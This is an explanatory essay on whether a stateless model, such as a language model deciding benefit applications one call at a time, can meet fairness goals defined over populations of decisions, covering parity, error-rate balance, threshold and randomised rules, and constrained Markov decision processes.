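# Can a Stateless Model Meet Goals That Hold Only Across a Population of Decisions?

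## One decision at a time, and goals about many decisions

A population-level specification is a requirement that a collection of decisions can meet or violate but no single decision can. Examples include equal approval rates for two groups of loan applicants and a cap on the share of harmless defendants whom a risk-scoring tool marks as dangerous. Such requirements have become more common since lenders, employers, hospitals and courts began using software to help judge people, because bias against a group often shows only in the totals.

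A stateless model's decision on a case can depend on that case, on things fixed beforehand and on chance, but not on earlier cases. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are stateless by default when a program sends them one request after another. A stateless model may still meet a requirement about totals, even though it never sees a total. A coin has no memory either, and about half of its tosses come up heads.

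### The benefits office

In an invented example, a public office uses a language model to decide applications for a housing benefit. Software sends each application in a separate call, a self-contained request that gets one reply. Every call contains the same written instructions (the prompt) followed by one applicant's file. The prompt sets out who is eligible and adds two instructions: never approve an application without proof of identity, and keep the approval rates of groups A and B within five percentage points of each other. Each file states the applicant's group. Removing that line would not reliably hide the group. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models readily infer traits such as age, location and gender from what people write.

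The identity rule applies to one file at a time. If the model approves an applicant who sent no proof, that file alone is enough to show the breach, and no decision on another file can repair it. If every decision follows the rule, the whole year's decisions do too, so a model that sees one case at a time has all the information it needs to comply.

Approval rates work differently. Suppose that in one month the office receives 100 applications from each group, and the model approves 54 from group A and 49 from group B. The gap is five points, which is within the limit. If one refusal in group A becomes an approval, the rates are 55 and 49 per cent, and the gap exceeds the limit. The failure can't be attributed to that approval alone, because the office would be back within its limit if the model had refused any one of the 55, or had approved one more person from group B. All 55 files may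 be in order, and 54 of them are identical approvals in the compliant and non-compliant versions of the month.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) treats fairness rules as conditions that a checker can test a program against. It raises the same difficulty about what should count as proof of a violation. In its example, a program approves 40 per cent of minority inputs and 70 per cent of majority inputs. A readable explanation of that violation may have to cover many inputs, possibly infinitely many.

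In *Hyperproperties*, the computer scientists Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish requirements that one run of a program can satisfy or violate by itself from requirements on the whole set of runs. Access control, under which every operation must match the rights of whoever requested it, applies to individual runs. An average response time of at most one second over all runs is a requirement on the set, because whether a delay in one run is acceptable depends on the delays in all the others. They also note that a single run can satisfy a requirement on the average response time within each run, so the classification depends on what counts as a run. If a run is one call, no single run can satisfy or violate the five-point instruction. If a run is the office's whole year, from first file to last, the instruction becomes an ordinary requirement on that run, but the model in a single call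 does not last the year.

### What a stateless model has and what it lacks

Written out, a stateless model's decision on case number *t* is

decision(*t*) = *f*( case(*t*), *u*(*t*); weights, instructions ).

The weights are the numbers set in the model by training, *u*(*t*) is a new random draw for each call, and *f* is the same function every time. Earlier cases and decisions are not inputs to *f*. Averaging over the random draw gives each possible file a probability of approval, and this map from files to probabilities is the fixed rule. If the model uses no randomness, every probability is either 0 or 1. If it uses randomness, a borderline file might get 0.7. An identical file six months later would also get 0.7, whatever had happened in between, although the two applicants might receive different answers. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016)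 also allow for chance by defining their predictor as a possibly randomised function of a person's features and group.

In a related distinction from the study of sequential decisions, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, define a Markovian policy as one that assigns probabilities to actions given the current state, and a non-Markovian policy as one that assigns them given the whole history of states and actions. A fixed rule is a Markovian policy, provided that the "state" contains only the applicant's file. If the state also contained the number of approvals so far, the policy would still count as Markovian, but its decisions would depend on earlier cases.

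A stateless model can still have information about applicants as a group. Training may have given it a good picture of housing claims in general, and the prompt may include the fact that 60 per cent of last year's applicants from group A were eligible. Both are in place before the first case arrives, so both fit the definition. But if the office rewrites the prompt each morning with the previous day's approval rates, the office and its model together are no longer stateless. Each call is still self-contained, but information about earlier decisions now reaches later ones.

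Commercial services don't fit this definition exactly, partly because of where their randomness comes from. A language model normally picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a temperature of zero should remove the randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that even then, identical requests can produce different outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest cause. The provider processes a request together with other users' requests, and the size of this batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That changes the rounding, which can change the output. A decision can therefore depend on what other traffic arrives at the same time. But this traffic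 doesn't give the model a count of groups or approvals that it could use to balance its decisions, so it seems reasonable to treat its effect as noise.

The temperature setting has no effect on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam. DeepSeek's R1 model received the same problem twice at temperature zero and reached the same correct answer through different derivations. DeepSeek's documentation says R1 does not respond to the setting.

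The weights can also change. A model's name refers to whatever build the provider is serving at the time, so *Wrong and More Confident* logged the exact build and provider behind each response. The benefits office would need a similar log, since an update can replace one fixed rule with another halfway through the year.

### Four deployments of the same model

Whether a deployed model is stateless depends more on the software that assembles its input than on the model. The simplest arrangement is to make separate calls. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. In the economics exam, each request held the model's name, the question, a temperature, a length limit, an option for reporting costs and sometimes a choice of provider, and it offered the model no tools. The benefits office as first described is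 stateless for the same reason, but it would stop being so if the office gave the model a tool for searching past decisions.

The office could instead open one long conversation each morning and paste in file after file. The underlying interface would be the same. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the developer's program ordinarily sends the full history with every request, and that the earlier replies in that history need not have come from the model. Both companies now also offer ways to keep the history on their own servers. Either way, the model receives the fortieth file along with the previous 39 files and decisions. The fortieth decision can depend on them, so the model is not stateless across those cases. Its memory lasts only as long as the conversation, and the context window, the maximum amount of text that one request can involve, limits it further. If a conversation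 covers only one applicant, the model might ask for a missing payslip before deciding, but its decision is still independent of everyone else's.

An agent (a model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools over many steps) is harder to classify when it keeps a notes file, because the answer depends on what the file contains. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an agent a directory of files that persist between sessions; the model requests each read or write, and the developer's software carries it out. A file of eligibility guidelines that nobody changes is just a longer prompt, but a file in which the agent counts applications and approvals by group makes later decisions depend on earlier ones. Tracking approval rates for two groups takes only four totals. A record of every case could exceed 16,000 characters, the length above which the tool truncates its view of a text file, and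 the agent would then have to read it in pieces.

Many copies of the model can also work in parallel. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests at once, handles each one independently, and may process them at the same time and in any order. If the office submits its files this way, no copy has access to the others' decisions, and there may be no clear order in which the decisions were made. Giving each copy private notes would help only partly. A copy that had decided 50 files would have a record of those 50, so it would no longer be stateless, but it still would not have the office's approval rate. To track that rate, the copies need a shared record that stays current while all of them write to it.

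### Approval rates and error rates

Suppose the office again receives 100 applications from each group in another month, and later investigates all 200 thoroughly enough to learn who was really eligible.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, eligible | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Group A, not eligible | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Group B, eligible | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Group B, not eligible | 6 | 54 | 60 |

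Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The model approved 58 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B, so the gap is 16 points. Exact equality is a severe demand, and Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, define demographic parity with a tolerance, ε:

| P(approved given group A) − P(approved given group B) | ≤ ε.

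The office's instruction has this form, with ε = 0.05. Baumeister and colleagues build software that monitors a stream of decisions and continually updates its estimates of such probabilities. These estimates require many independent cases.

To calculate error rates, we need to know who was eligible as well as who got the money. In this office, a false positive is the approval of an ineligible applicant, and a false negative is the refusal of an eligible one. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) defines the false positive rate as the number of false positives divided by the number of people who were truly negative, which here means only the ineligible applicants. That rate is 4 out of 40 in group A and 6 out of 60 in group B, or 10 per cent in both. The false negative rate is the number of eligible applicants who were refused divided by the number of all eligible applicants,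 which is 6 out of 60 in group A and 4 out of 40 in group B, again 10 per cent in both. The office therefore exactly meets the condition that *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls error-rate balance, in which groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues call the same condition equalized odds.

So the same 200 decisions satisfy error-rate balance perfectly but miss the five-point limit by a wide margin, because 60 per cent of group A was eligible and only 40 per cent of group B. A model that made no mistakes would approve exactly those shares, leaving a gap of 20 points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because it lets an organisation accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the percentages match.

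On the table's figures, the office must approve 11 more people in group B to narrow the gap to five points if it leaves group A's decisions unchanged. At most four of these can be eligible people whom the model refused, and the other seven do not qualify. Group B's false positive rate then rises from 10 to about 22 per cent and its false negative rate falls to zero, so the two groups' error rates are no longer balanced.

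Who suffers from an error depends on what "positive" means. Chouldechova studies COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend, where a positive is a high-risk rating. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Those false positives harmed the defendants. In the benefits office, a false positive costs public money, while a false negative leaves an eligible family without help.

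Both measures come entirely from the eight counts in the table. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious because they depend only on how decisions, groups and true outcomes occur together, not on what is in the files or how the model reached its answer. An auditor with all 200 results needs nothing else to calculate the measures, but the model is given only one file at a time and has none of the counts.

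Before the office tries to close its 16-point gap, it has to decide what its instruction means, because "approval rates" could refer to the model's general tendency or to the actual rates in a particular month. It can then ask which versions of the goal a fixed rule could satisfy. Some fixed rules require approving a borderline file seven times in ten, which a language model may not do reliably. Where no fixed rule is enough, the office has to decide whether to add a record of past decisions, later information about who was actually eligible, or a way for parallel copies of the model to coordinate.

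## What a required rate can mean

The benefits office's five-point instruction has at least five readings, and the same year of decisions can satisfy some of them and violate others.

Among the first *t* cases, let n_A(*t*) be the number of applicants from group A and k_A(*t*) the number of them whom the model approved, and likewise for group B. The gap between the realised rates after *t* cases is

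gap(*t*) = k_A(*t*) / n_A(*t*) − k_B(*t*) / n_B(*t*).

The expected rate p_A is the probability that the model's fixed rule approves an applicant picked at random from group A's whole population. It is not calculated from these counts. In the table, ε is the tolerance (0.05 for the office), *T* is the number of cases in the window, *b* is a burn-in (opening cases for which nobody checks the rate), and q_A and q_B are numbers of approvals the office fixes in advance.

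| Reading | Condition | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal expected rates | −ε ≤ p_A − p_B ≤ ε | The rule and the population it faces |
| Equal realised rates at the end of a window | −ε ≤ gap(*T*) ≤ ε | The counts after case *T* |
| Equal running rates | −ε ≤ gap(*t*) ≤ ε for every *t* ≥ *b* | One case with too large a gap proves a breach |
| Equal rates in the limit | gap(*t*) → 0 as *t* → ∞ | No finite record |
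| Exact quota | k_A(*T*) = q_A and k_B(*T*) = q_B | The counts after case *T* |

Without a tolerance, a requirement that two groups have exactly the same realised rate can sometimes be met only by approving everyone or refusing everyone. This happens if 100 people apply from group A and 97 from group B, because no fraction between 0 and 1 with denominator 97 equals one with denominator 100. Requiring running rates to match with no tolerance is stricter still. Each decision can change only one group's rate, so the equality breaks as soon as either group has had both an approval and a refusal.

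A quota differs from the other readings because it fixes numbers of people, not shares. If 100 people apply from each group, a quota of 50 approvals per group gives both groups a rate of 50 per cent. If only 80 apply from group B, its rate rises to 62.5 per cent while group A's stays at 50. To set a quota that gives equal rates, the office would need to know beforehand how many people will apply from each group.

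### Equal totals by different routes

A requirement that applies only at the end of a window doesn't constrain what happens before then. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with two schedules for sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In one schedule, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. In the other, which is meant to be more economical, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. Both countries end with 40,000 doses under either schedule, but early doses may prevent illness that later ones cannot.

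| Month | A's total so far | B's total so far | A's lead so far | A's lead in that month alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | −20,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 | −20,000 |

To express the difference, Alamdari and colleagues start with a status function *U*. It takes the history *h*(*t*) of everything up to step *t* and returns a list of how well each party has done, such as doses received. An aggregation function *W* turns that list into one fairness score, and an extended version, *W*\*, does the same for a series of lists taken at different times. Their four definitions differ in when they look:

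- long-term fairness = *W*( *U*(*h*(*T*)) ), which looks once, at the end;
- periodic fairness = *W*\*( *U*(*h*(*p*)), *U*(*h*(2*p*)), *U*(*h*(3*p*)), … ), which looks every *p* steps;
- anytime fairness = *W*\*( *U*(*h*(1)), *U*(*h*(2)), …, *U*(*h*(*T*)) ), which looks after every step;
- bounded fairness = *W*\* applied to *U* at whichever points a filter selects, for example after each million vaccines.

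These are scores, but adding a threshold makes them pass-or-fail conditions. Long-term fairness then corresponds to the end-of-window reading, and anytime fairness corresponds to the running reading if *W*\* keeps only the worst moment.

The choice of *W*\* can matter as much as the choice of when to look. In a lending simulation, Alamdari and colleagues score each moment by the negative of the difference in the number of loans between two groups, so higher is better. With the month-end totals in the table, the uneven schedule scores −20,000, −40,000, −20,000 and 0. Its overall score is zero if *W*\* keeps only the last value, −20,000 if *W*\* takes the average, and −40,000 if *W*\* keeps the worst month. The even schedule scores zero in all three cases.

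The last two columns of the table show that "Check the rates every month" is also ambiguous. It could mean checking the totals since the start or counting each month separately. Shipments to B in months 3 and 4 correct the imbalance in the running totals, but they are two new violations, in the opposite direction, if each month is counted separately. An office that favoured group A in January and made up for it in February would fail both months on separate counts, but would comply by the end of February on running totals. The definitions allow either interpretation, since *U* can count the whole history or only its latest part, so whoever writes the instruction has to choose.

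Alamdari and colleagues also consider whether time spent behind and time spent ahead should cancel out. They measure a party's treatment at each moment as its status minus the average status of all parties, and add up these differences over time. Country B is 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 doses below the average in the first three months and level in the fourth, which gives a total of −40,000. To erase that deficit, B would have to spend some time above the average, even though the countries' final totals are equal.

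Each score so far applies to one history. A policy can produce many histories, and Alamdari and colleagues score a policy by the average score of the histories it might generate. This differs from comparing the parties' expected amounts. Suppose a planner tosses a single coin and sends all 80,000 doses to the winning country. Each country's expected delivery is 40,000, so the expected amounts are equal. Yet every history ends with a difference of 80,000, so the average difference is also 80,000. An office that cares about what actually happens to its applicants should therefore require more than equal expected rates.

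### An alternating sequence and a fair coin

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, split the goal by time horizon. Their main example is an online platform that shows each visitor an advertisement from one of two companies, in proportion to their bids. If the bids are equal, each company should get half of the placements. Because showing one company's advertisement means not showing the other's, a single share is enough to measure fairness. Let *m*(*t*) be the first company's share of the first *t* placements. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the short term, the definitions become

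- point fairness at time *t*: 0.4 ≤ *m*(*t*) ≤ 0.6;
- running fairness: 0.4 ≤ *m*(*t*) ≤ 0.6 for every *t* ≥ *b*;
- limit fairness: *m*(*t*) → 0.5 as *t* → ∞.

The running target is what the platform will tolerate along the way, and the limit target is what it wants in the end. Meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A share that settles at 0.58 keeps meeting the running target but misses the limit target. If the platform shows the first company's advertisement to 1,000 visitors in a row and then alternates strictly, it meets the limit target, but its running share stays above 0.6 until about the 5,000th visitor.

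Cano and colleagues connect running and limit fairness with an older distinction from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Running fairness is a safety property, which forbids something bad, so a breach happens at a definite moment. Limit fairness is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually, and no finite stretch of behaviour can rule that out. For a public office, limit fairness is a weak promise on its own, because the first ten years of decisions, however lopsided, are compatible with equality in the limit.

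Strict alternation from the first visitor does well by nearly every measure. The share is exactly one half after every even number of placements, stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from the fourth placement onwards, and converges to one half. Alternation also meets an exact quota of 50 in every 100. But no individual placement has a 50 per cent chance of going either way. Anyone who knows the last result can predict the next, and someone who can choose their place in the queue can control the outcome.

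Alternation can also balance the overall approval rate without balancing the rates of each group. Suppose applications to the benefits office happen to arrive from groups A and B in the order A, B, A, B, and the model approves every other file, starting with the first. Its overall approval rate is 50 per cent after every pair of files, but group A's rate is 100 per cent and group B's is zero.

Most of these results reverse for a fair coin. Every toss has exactly the required probability, regardless of who is next in the queue, and the share of heads converges to one half with probability one. But 100 tosses produce exactly 50 heads only about 8 per cent of the time, and long streaks are still possible. Cano and colleagues likewise point out that classifiers that are fair on average over a fixed population can still produce a badly skewed history of actual decisions.

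Cano and colleagues use a softer form of the requirement, in which running fairness must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure that the operator accepts. Independent coin tosses can meet this form if the tolerance is wide enough and the burn-in is long enough. They cannot meet a version that allows no failures, which needs something like a shield, a program that watches the count and overrides some decisions. The instruction "Keep the rates within five points" doesn't specify which version the office wants.

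### One run or a set of runs

Clarkson and Schneider give a formal way to classify these readings. They model a run as a sequence of states, and a system as the set *S* of all runs it can produce. A trace property *P* is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are acceptable (*S* ⊆ *P*). A hyperproperty *H* is a set of acceptable systems, and a system satisfies it if it is one of them (*S* ∈ *H*).

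The main examples come from computer security. Under a policy called noninterference, commands from users with high security clearance must have no effect that users with low clearance can observe. A single run cannot show whether a system complies, because compliance depends on whether the system also has a matching run, without the high-clearance commands, that looks the same to low-clearance users.

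Every reading of the office's rule about rates is a hyperproperty if a run is a single call. The end-of-window, running and quota readings become trace properties if the run is instead the whole stream of cases, and so does the limit reading if that stream never ends.

Even a complete stream of decisions is not enough to determine whether a rule's expected rates are equal, because that depends on which other streams the rule could have produced and how probable each was. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, and a rule biased against group B can by luck produce a year with no gap. The same goes for requirements that hold "with probability at least 1 − δ". An auditor with one year of records can therefore check directly whether that year's realised rates were close enough, but can only estimate whether the rule's expected rates are.

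Clarkson and Schneider show that narrowing a system's behaviour by removing some of its possible runs never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original was allowed to do, but it leaks the secret.

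Something similar could happen at the benefits office if its guidelines accept either answer on a borderline file. A new prompt could approve borderline files from group A and refuse those from group B. Every decision would follow the guidelines, but the new prompt could open a gap in approval rates between the groups that the old prompt did not have. Checking each decision against the guidelines would not catch the change.

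### The four-fifths guideline

A well-known American test of hiring and promotion compares realised rates. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For two groups, the condition for passing is

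lower selection rate / higher selection rate ≥ 0.8.

The Guidelines cover employment, not benefits, but the office's figures can show how the four-fifths test works. Approval rates of 58 and 42 per cent give a ratio of 0.72, which fails, while 54 and 49 per cent give 0.91, which passes. The test and the office's five-point limit can give different results. Rates of 10 and 7 per cent fail the test but are within the limit, while rates of 90 and 80 per cent pass the test but exceed the limit.

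Small samples make the ratio unstable. Suppose an employer hires 8 of 40 applicants from group A and 3 of 20 from group B. The rates are 20 and 15 per cent, and the ratio is 0.75. If one of group A's jobs had gone to an applicant from group B instead, the rates would be 17.5 and 20 per cent, and group B would have the higher rate. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller difference may count if it is significant both statistically and in practice. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the effects of the same procedure elsewhere.

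With these provisions, the guideline combines two readings. Employers calculate a realised rate at the end of a window, but the significance test and the option to lengthen the window make sense only if that rate is evidence of how the selection procedure tends to treat each group, which is close to its expected rate. An employer that fails the test can still defend the procedure by showing that it is relevant to the job, so the test is not a quota either.

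The guideline's legal standing became uncertain in 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, describes the Guidelines as still in effect but concludes that they are unconstitutional. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination, and disparate-impact liability makes employers legally responsible for practices that disadvantage one group more than others. The opinion objects to holding employers liable for unequal effects without considering likely intent, and to the detailed studies that the Guidelines demand from employers who want to justify a test. It does not discuss the four-fifths comparison, and it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

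The opinion did not change the statute, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to go further and rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the rescission would not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the federal government's personnel office had already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules on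 31 July.

The opinion also affects how an employer that uses software to select people can pursue a target rate. The Office of Legal Counsel considers racial quotas inherently unconstitutional, and it treats even neutral-looking steps as intentional discrimination if they are meant to change the racial balance. On that view, checking the ratio at the end of the year to find a faulty test may be acceptable, but an agent that adjusted its later decisions by race to keep the ratio above 0.8 would be discriminating.

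## When a fixed rule is enough

A stateless model can meet a goal about expected rates without any record of its decisions, provided that someone works out the right fixed rule in advance. The argument has five premises:

1. The goal concerns expected rates, not the counts in a particular month or year.
2. Whoever sets the rule knows the population it will face, and that population does not change.
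3. The rule can use each applicant's group, or details that reveal the group well enough.
4. At least one way of deciding, with or without memory, meets the goal.
5. The rule may use chance.

If all five hold, some fixed rule meets the goal.

To see why, suppose that an official who remembers every case decides the applications and meets the goal, perhaps by becoming stricter with one group after a run of approvals. Let g_t(*x*) be the official's probability of approving file *x* if it arrives as case number *t*, averaged over all the earlier cases and decisions there might have been. Averaging again over the *T* positions in the queue gives a fixed rule:

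*f*(*x*) = [ g_1(*x*) + g_2(*x*) + … + g_T(*x*) ] / *T*.

If applicants arrive independently from a stable population, earlier events do not affect which file comes next. The fixed rule therefore approves each kind of file as often, on average, as the official does. Approval rates and error rates depend only on how often each kind of file gets each decision, so their expected values are also the same. The rule may have to decide at random, because *f*(*x*) can lie between 0 and 1 even if the official never does so. If the official approves a borderline file after some histories and refuses it after others, the rule might approve it with probability 0.7.

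### One threshold per group

For demographic parity, the rule can be simple. In the invented population below, the two groups are equal in size, and a score gives each applicant's chance of being eligible. The scores are accurate for both groups. As before, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B are eligible.

| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B | Chance of approval in A | Chance of approval in B |
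|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 30% | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

If the office approved everyone with a score of 0.5 or more, it would approve 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. The rule in the table raises A's threshold to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, which brings both rates to 60 per cent. Approving everyone in group B with a score of exactly 0.3 would push B's rate above 60 per cent, so the rule approves each of them with probability two-thirds.

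The parity rule is less accurate than the single threshold, with an average of 56 mistakes instead of 48 for 100 applicants from each group. Group A's total stays at 24, while group B's rises from 24 to 32. In group B, the office pays 26 ineligible people instead of 12, but refuses 6 eligible people instead of 12. Parity does not determine which rate the groups should share. A common rate of 40 per cent would also lead to 56 mistakes, but more of them would be refusals of eligible people.

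*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that one threshold per group is the best way to achieve parity. Its example is judges who detain defendants before trial. For a given detention rate shared by all groups, detaining the riskiest people in each group up to that rate prevents the most crime. The proof assumes that risk scores vary smoothly, with no clump of people at any one score, so the rule needs no coin. The rule in the table needs one only because 30 per cent of group B has the same score.

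*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses a diabetes example to show who is worse off when screening rates are made equal across groups. Screening everyone whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5 per cent would reach about 85 per cent of people overall, but the share would differ by racial and ethnic group. Screening the riskiest 85 per cent of each group would make the rates equal, but it would also skip some people above 1.5 per cent in the high-risk groups and screen some people below it in the low-risk groups.

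The office could get the same result by subtracting 0.2 from every score in group A, adding 0.2 to every score in group B, and comparing all the results with 0.5. It can decide files at exactly 0.5 either way. The 0.2 is a fixed penalty on decisions that widen the gap. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most accurate rules under several common fairness limits have this form, even when there are more than two possible decisions. These rules adjust the ordinary scores by fixed penalties, pick the decision with the highest result, and need randomness only to break ties.

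### Tossing a coin between two rules

Error-rate balance is harder because two rates have to match at once. A threshold determines both a group's false positive rate and its true positive rate, which is the share of eligible applicants who get approved (one minus the false negative rate). Moving the threshold changes both rates together, along the group's ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues point out that two groups' curves may meet only at the ends, where the rule approves everyone or no one.

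Suppose that a strict threshold gives group A a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.5, and a lenient one gives it 0.3 and 0.7. For group B, the office has a threshold with rates of 0.2 and 0.6. Neither of A's thresholds matches B's. But the office can toss a fair coin for each applicant in group A and apply the strict threshold on heads and the lenient one on tails. Group A's expected rates are then

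- false positive rate: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.2;
- true positive rate: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6.

The coin affects only people whose scores fall between the two thresholds, since everyone else gets the same decision under both. These people make up 20 per cent of group A's ineligible applicants and 20 per cent of its eligible ones, so approving half of them adds ten percentage points to each of the strict threshold's rates. With a biased coin, the office could reach any other point on the line between the two thresholds' pairs of rates. Hardt and colleagues show that a mixture of two thresholds per group is always enough, because there are only two rates to match.

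Their method also works if the model gives only a verdict and no score. Suppose the model's verdicts have a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in group A, against 0.2 and 0.6 in group B. A small program could then confirm four-fifths of the model's approvals in group A at random and overturn two-fifteenths of its refusals:

- false positive rate: 0.1 × 4/5 + 0.9 × 2/15 = 0.2;
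- true positive rate: 0.7 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 2/15 = 0.6.

The program needs only the verdict, the group and a random number, so the combined system is still stateless. But this correction makes the decisions worse for group A without improving them for group B. Under error-rate balance, the group whose applicants are hardest to judge limits how accurate the decisions can be for everyone. Hardt and colleagues consider this a useful incentive, because an organisation that wants more accurate decisions has to get better information about that group.

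*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to the coin's effect on individuals. In the first example, an applicant from group A just below the lenient threshold has no chance of approval, while one just above it has a 50 per cent chance. Everyone in group A between the thresholds has that same chance, even though some have much stronger claims than others, and nobody in group B can get those odds.

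Often the office doesn't need to randomize. Hardt and colleagues show that one threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, a weaker goal that requires only the true positive rates to match, as long as the ROC curves have no gaps. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) recount a more general result in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. The statisticians Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that if no single case has a positive probability of occurring, a fixed rule can match the expected results of any randomized rule. It can do so for several populations at once, such as the eligible and ineligible members of both groups.

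In the benefits office, application numbers could replace the coin. The rule would be to approve files between the thresholds if the number is even and refuse them if it is odd. The same file would then always get the same answer, and the expected rates would still match if the numbers are unrelated to eligibility. Applicants must not be able to choose their numbers. If the office wants a real coin toss, ordinary software can supply the random number, whether or not the language model could do so reliably.

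### The counting happens in advance

Whoever sets these rules does the counting beforehand, on the data used to set them, so nobody has to count decisions as they are made. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3 depend on how scores are distributed in each group. Hardt and colleagues note that their method needs the joint distribution of scores, groups and true outcomes to construct the rule, but only the applicant's own score and group to apply it.

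*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats training as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier (a rule that sorts cases into categories), and the other sets a penalty for violating each fairness constraint. They respond to each other over many rounds, and the average of their choices converges on a solution in which neither can do better by changing. Training therefore keeps track of violations and reacts to them, as the official with a good memory would. But the result is a fixed mixture of classifiers, and the penalties no longer change once training ends.

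In practice, the office would know its population only through a sample of past applicants. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, construct rules with a guarantee for this situation:

P( unfairness of the rule ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here, unfairness means a gap in expected rates, such as true positive rates, and α is the largest gap tolerated. The guarantee holds for finite samples and makes no assumption about the population's distribution, but the sample must come from the population that the rule will face. The small probability δ accounts for an unlucky sample of past applicants, but not for chance variation in next year's decisions, which can make the realised gap larger than α even when the expected gap is within it.

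### When decisions affect later cases

The argument so far assumes that today's decisions don't affect who applies tomorrow. But a family the office refuses may fall behind on rent and apply again in a worse position. Researchers model such situations as Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the decision-maker's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process also limits the expected averages or totals of certain costs.

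The standard result is that memory is unnecessary here as well. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states it for long-run averages: even if the decision-maker may use the whole history, there is an optimal policy that uses only the current state and chance. The proof relies on the occupation measure μ(*s*, *a*), the expected share of time that the process spends in state *s* with the decision-maker taking action *a*. Any policy's occupation measure can be turned into a memoryless policy that chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability

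π(*a* | *s*) = μ(*s*, *a*) / Σ μ(*s*, *a*′),

where the sum runs over all the available actions *a*′. The new policy spends the same share of time on each combination of state and action, so its average costs and rewards are also the same. This is the averaging argument about the official again, except that decisions can now change what comes next.

Altman's *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) proves a version of this for problems that may have infinitely many states and that give less weight to later costs and rewards. Memoryless policies also need little randomisation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for a class of problems with finitely many states, that some optimal policy under *K* constraints randomises in at most *K* states. The parity rule in the table fits this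 pattern, with one constraint and one kind of file that needs randomisation. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that randomisation is unnecessary if each individual state always has probability zero. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) proves that, without that condition, a mixture of at most *d* + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy on *d* expected totals.

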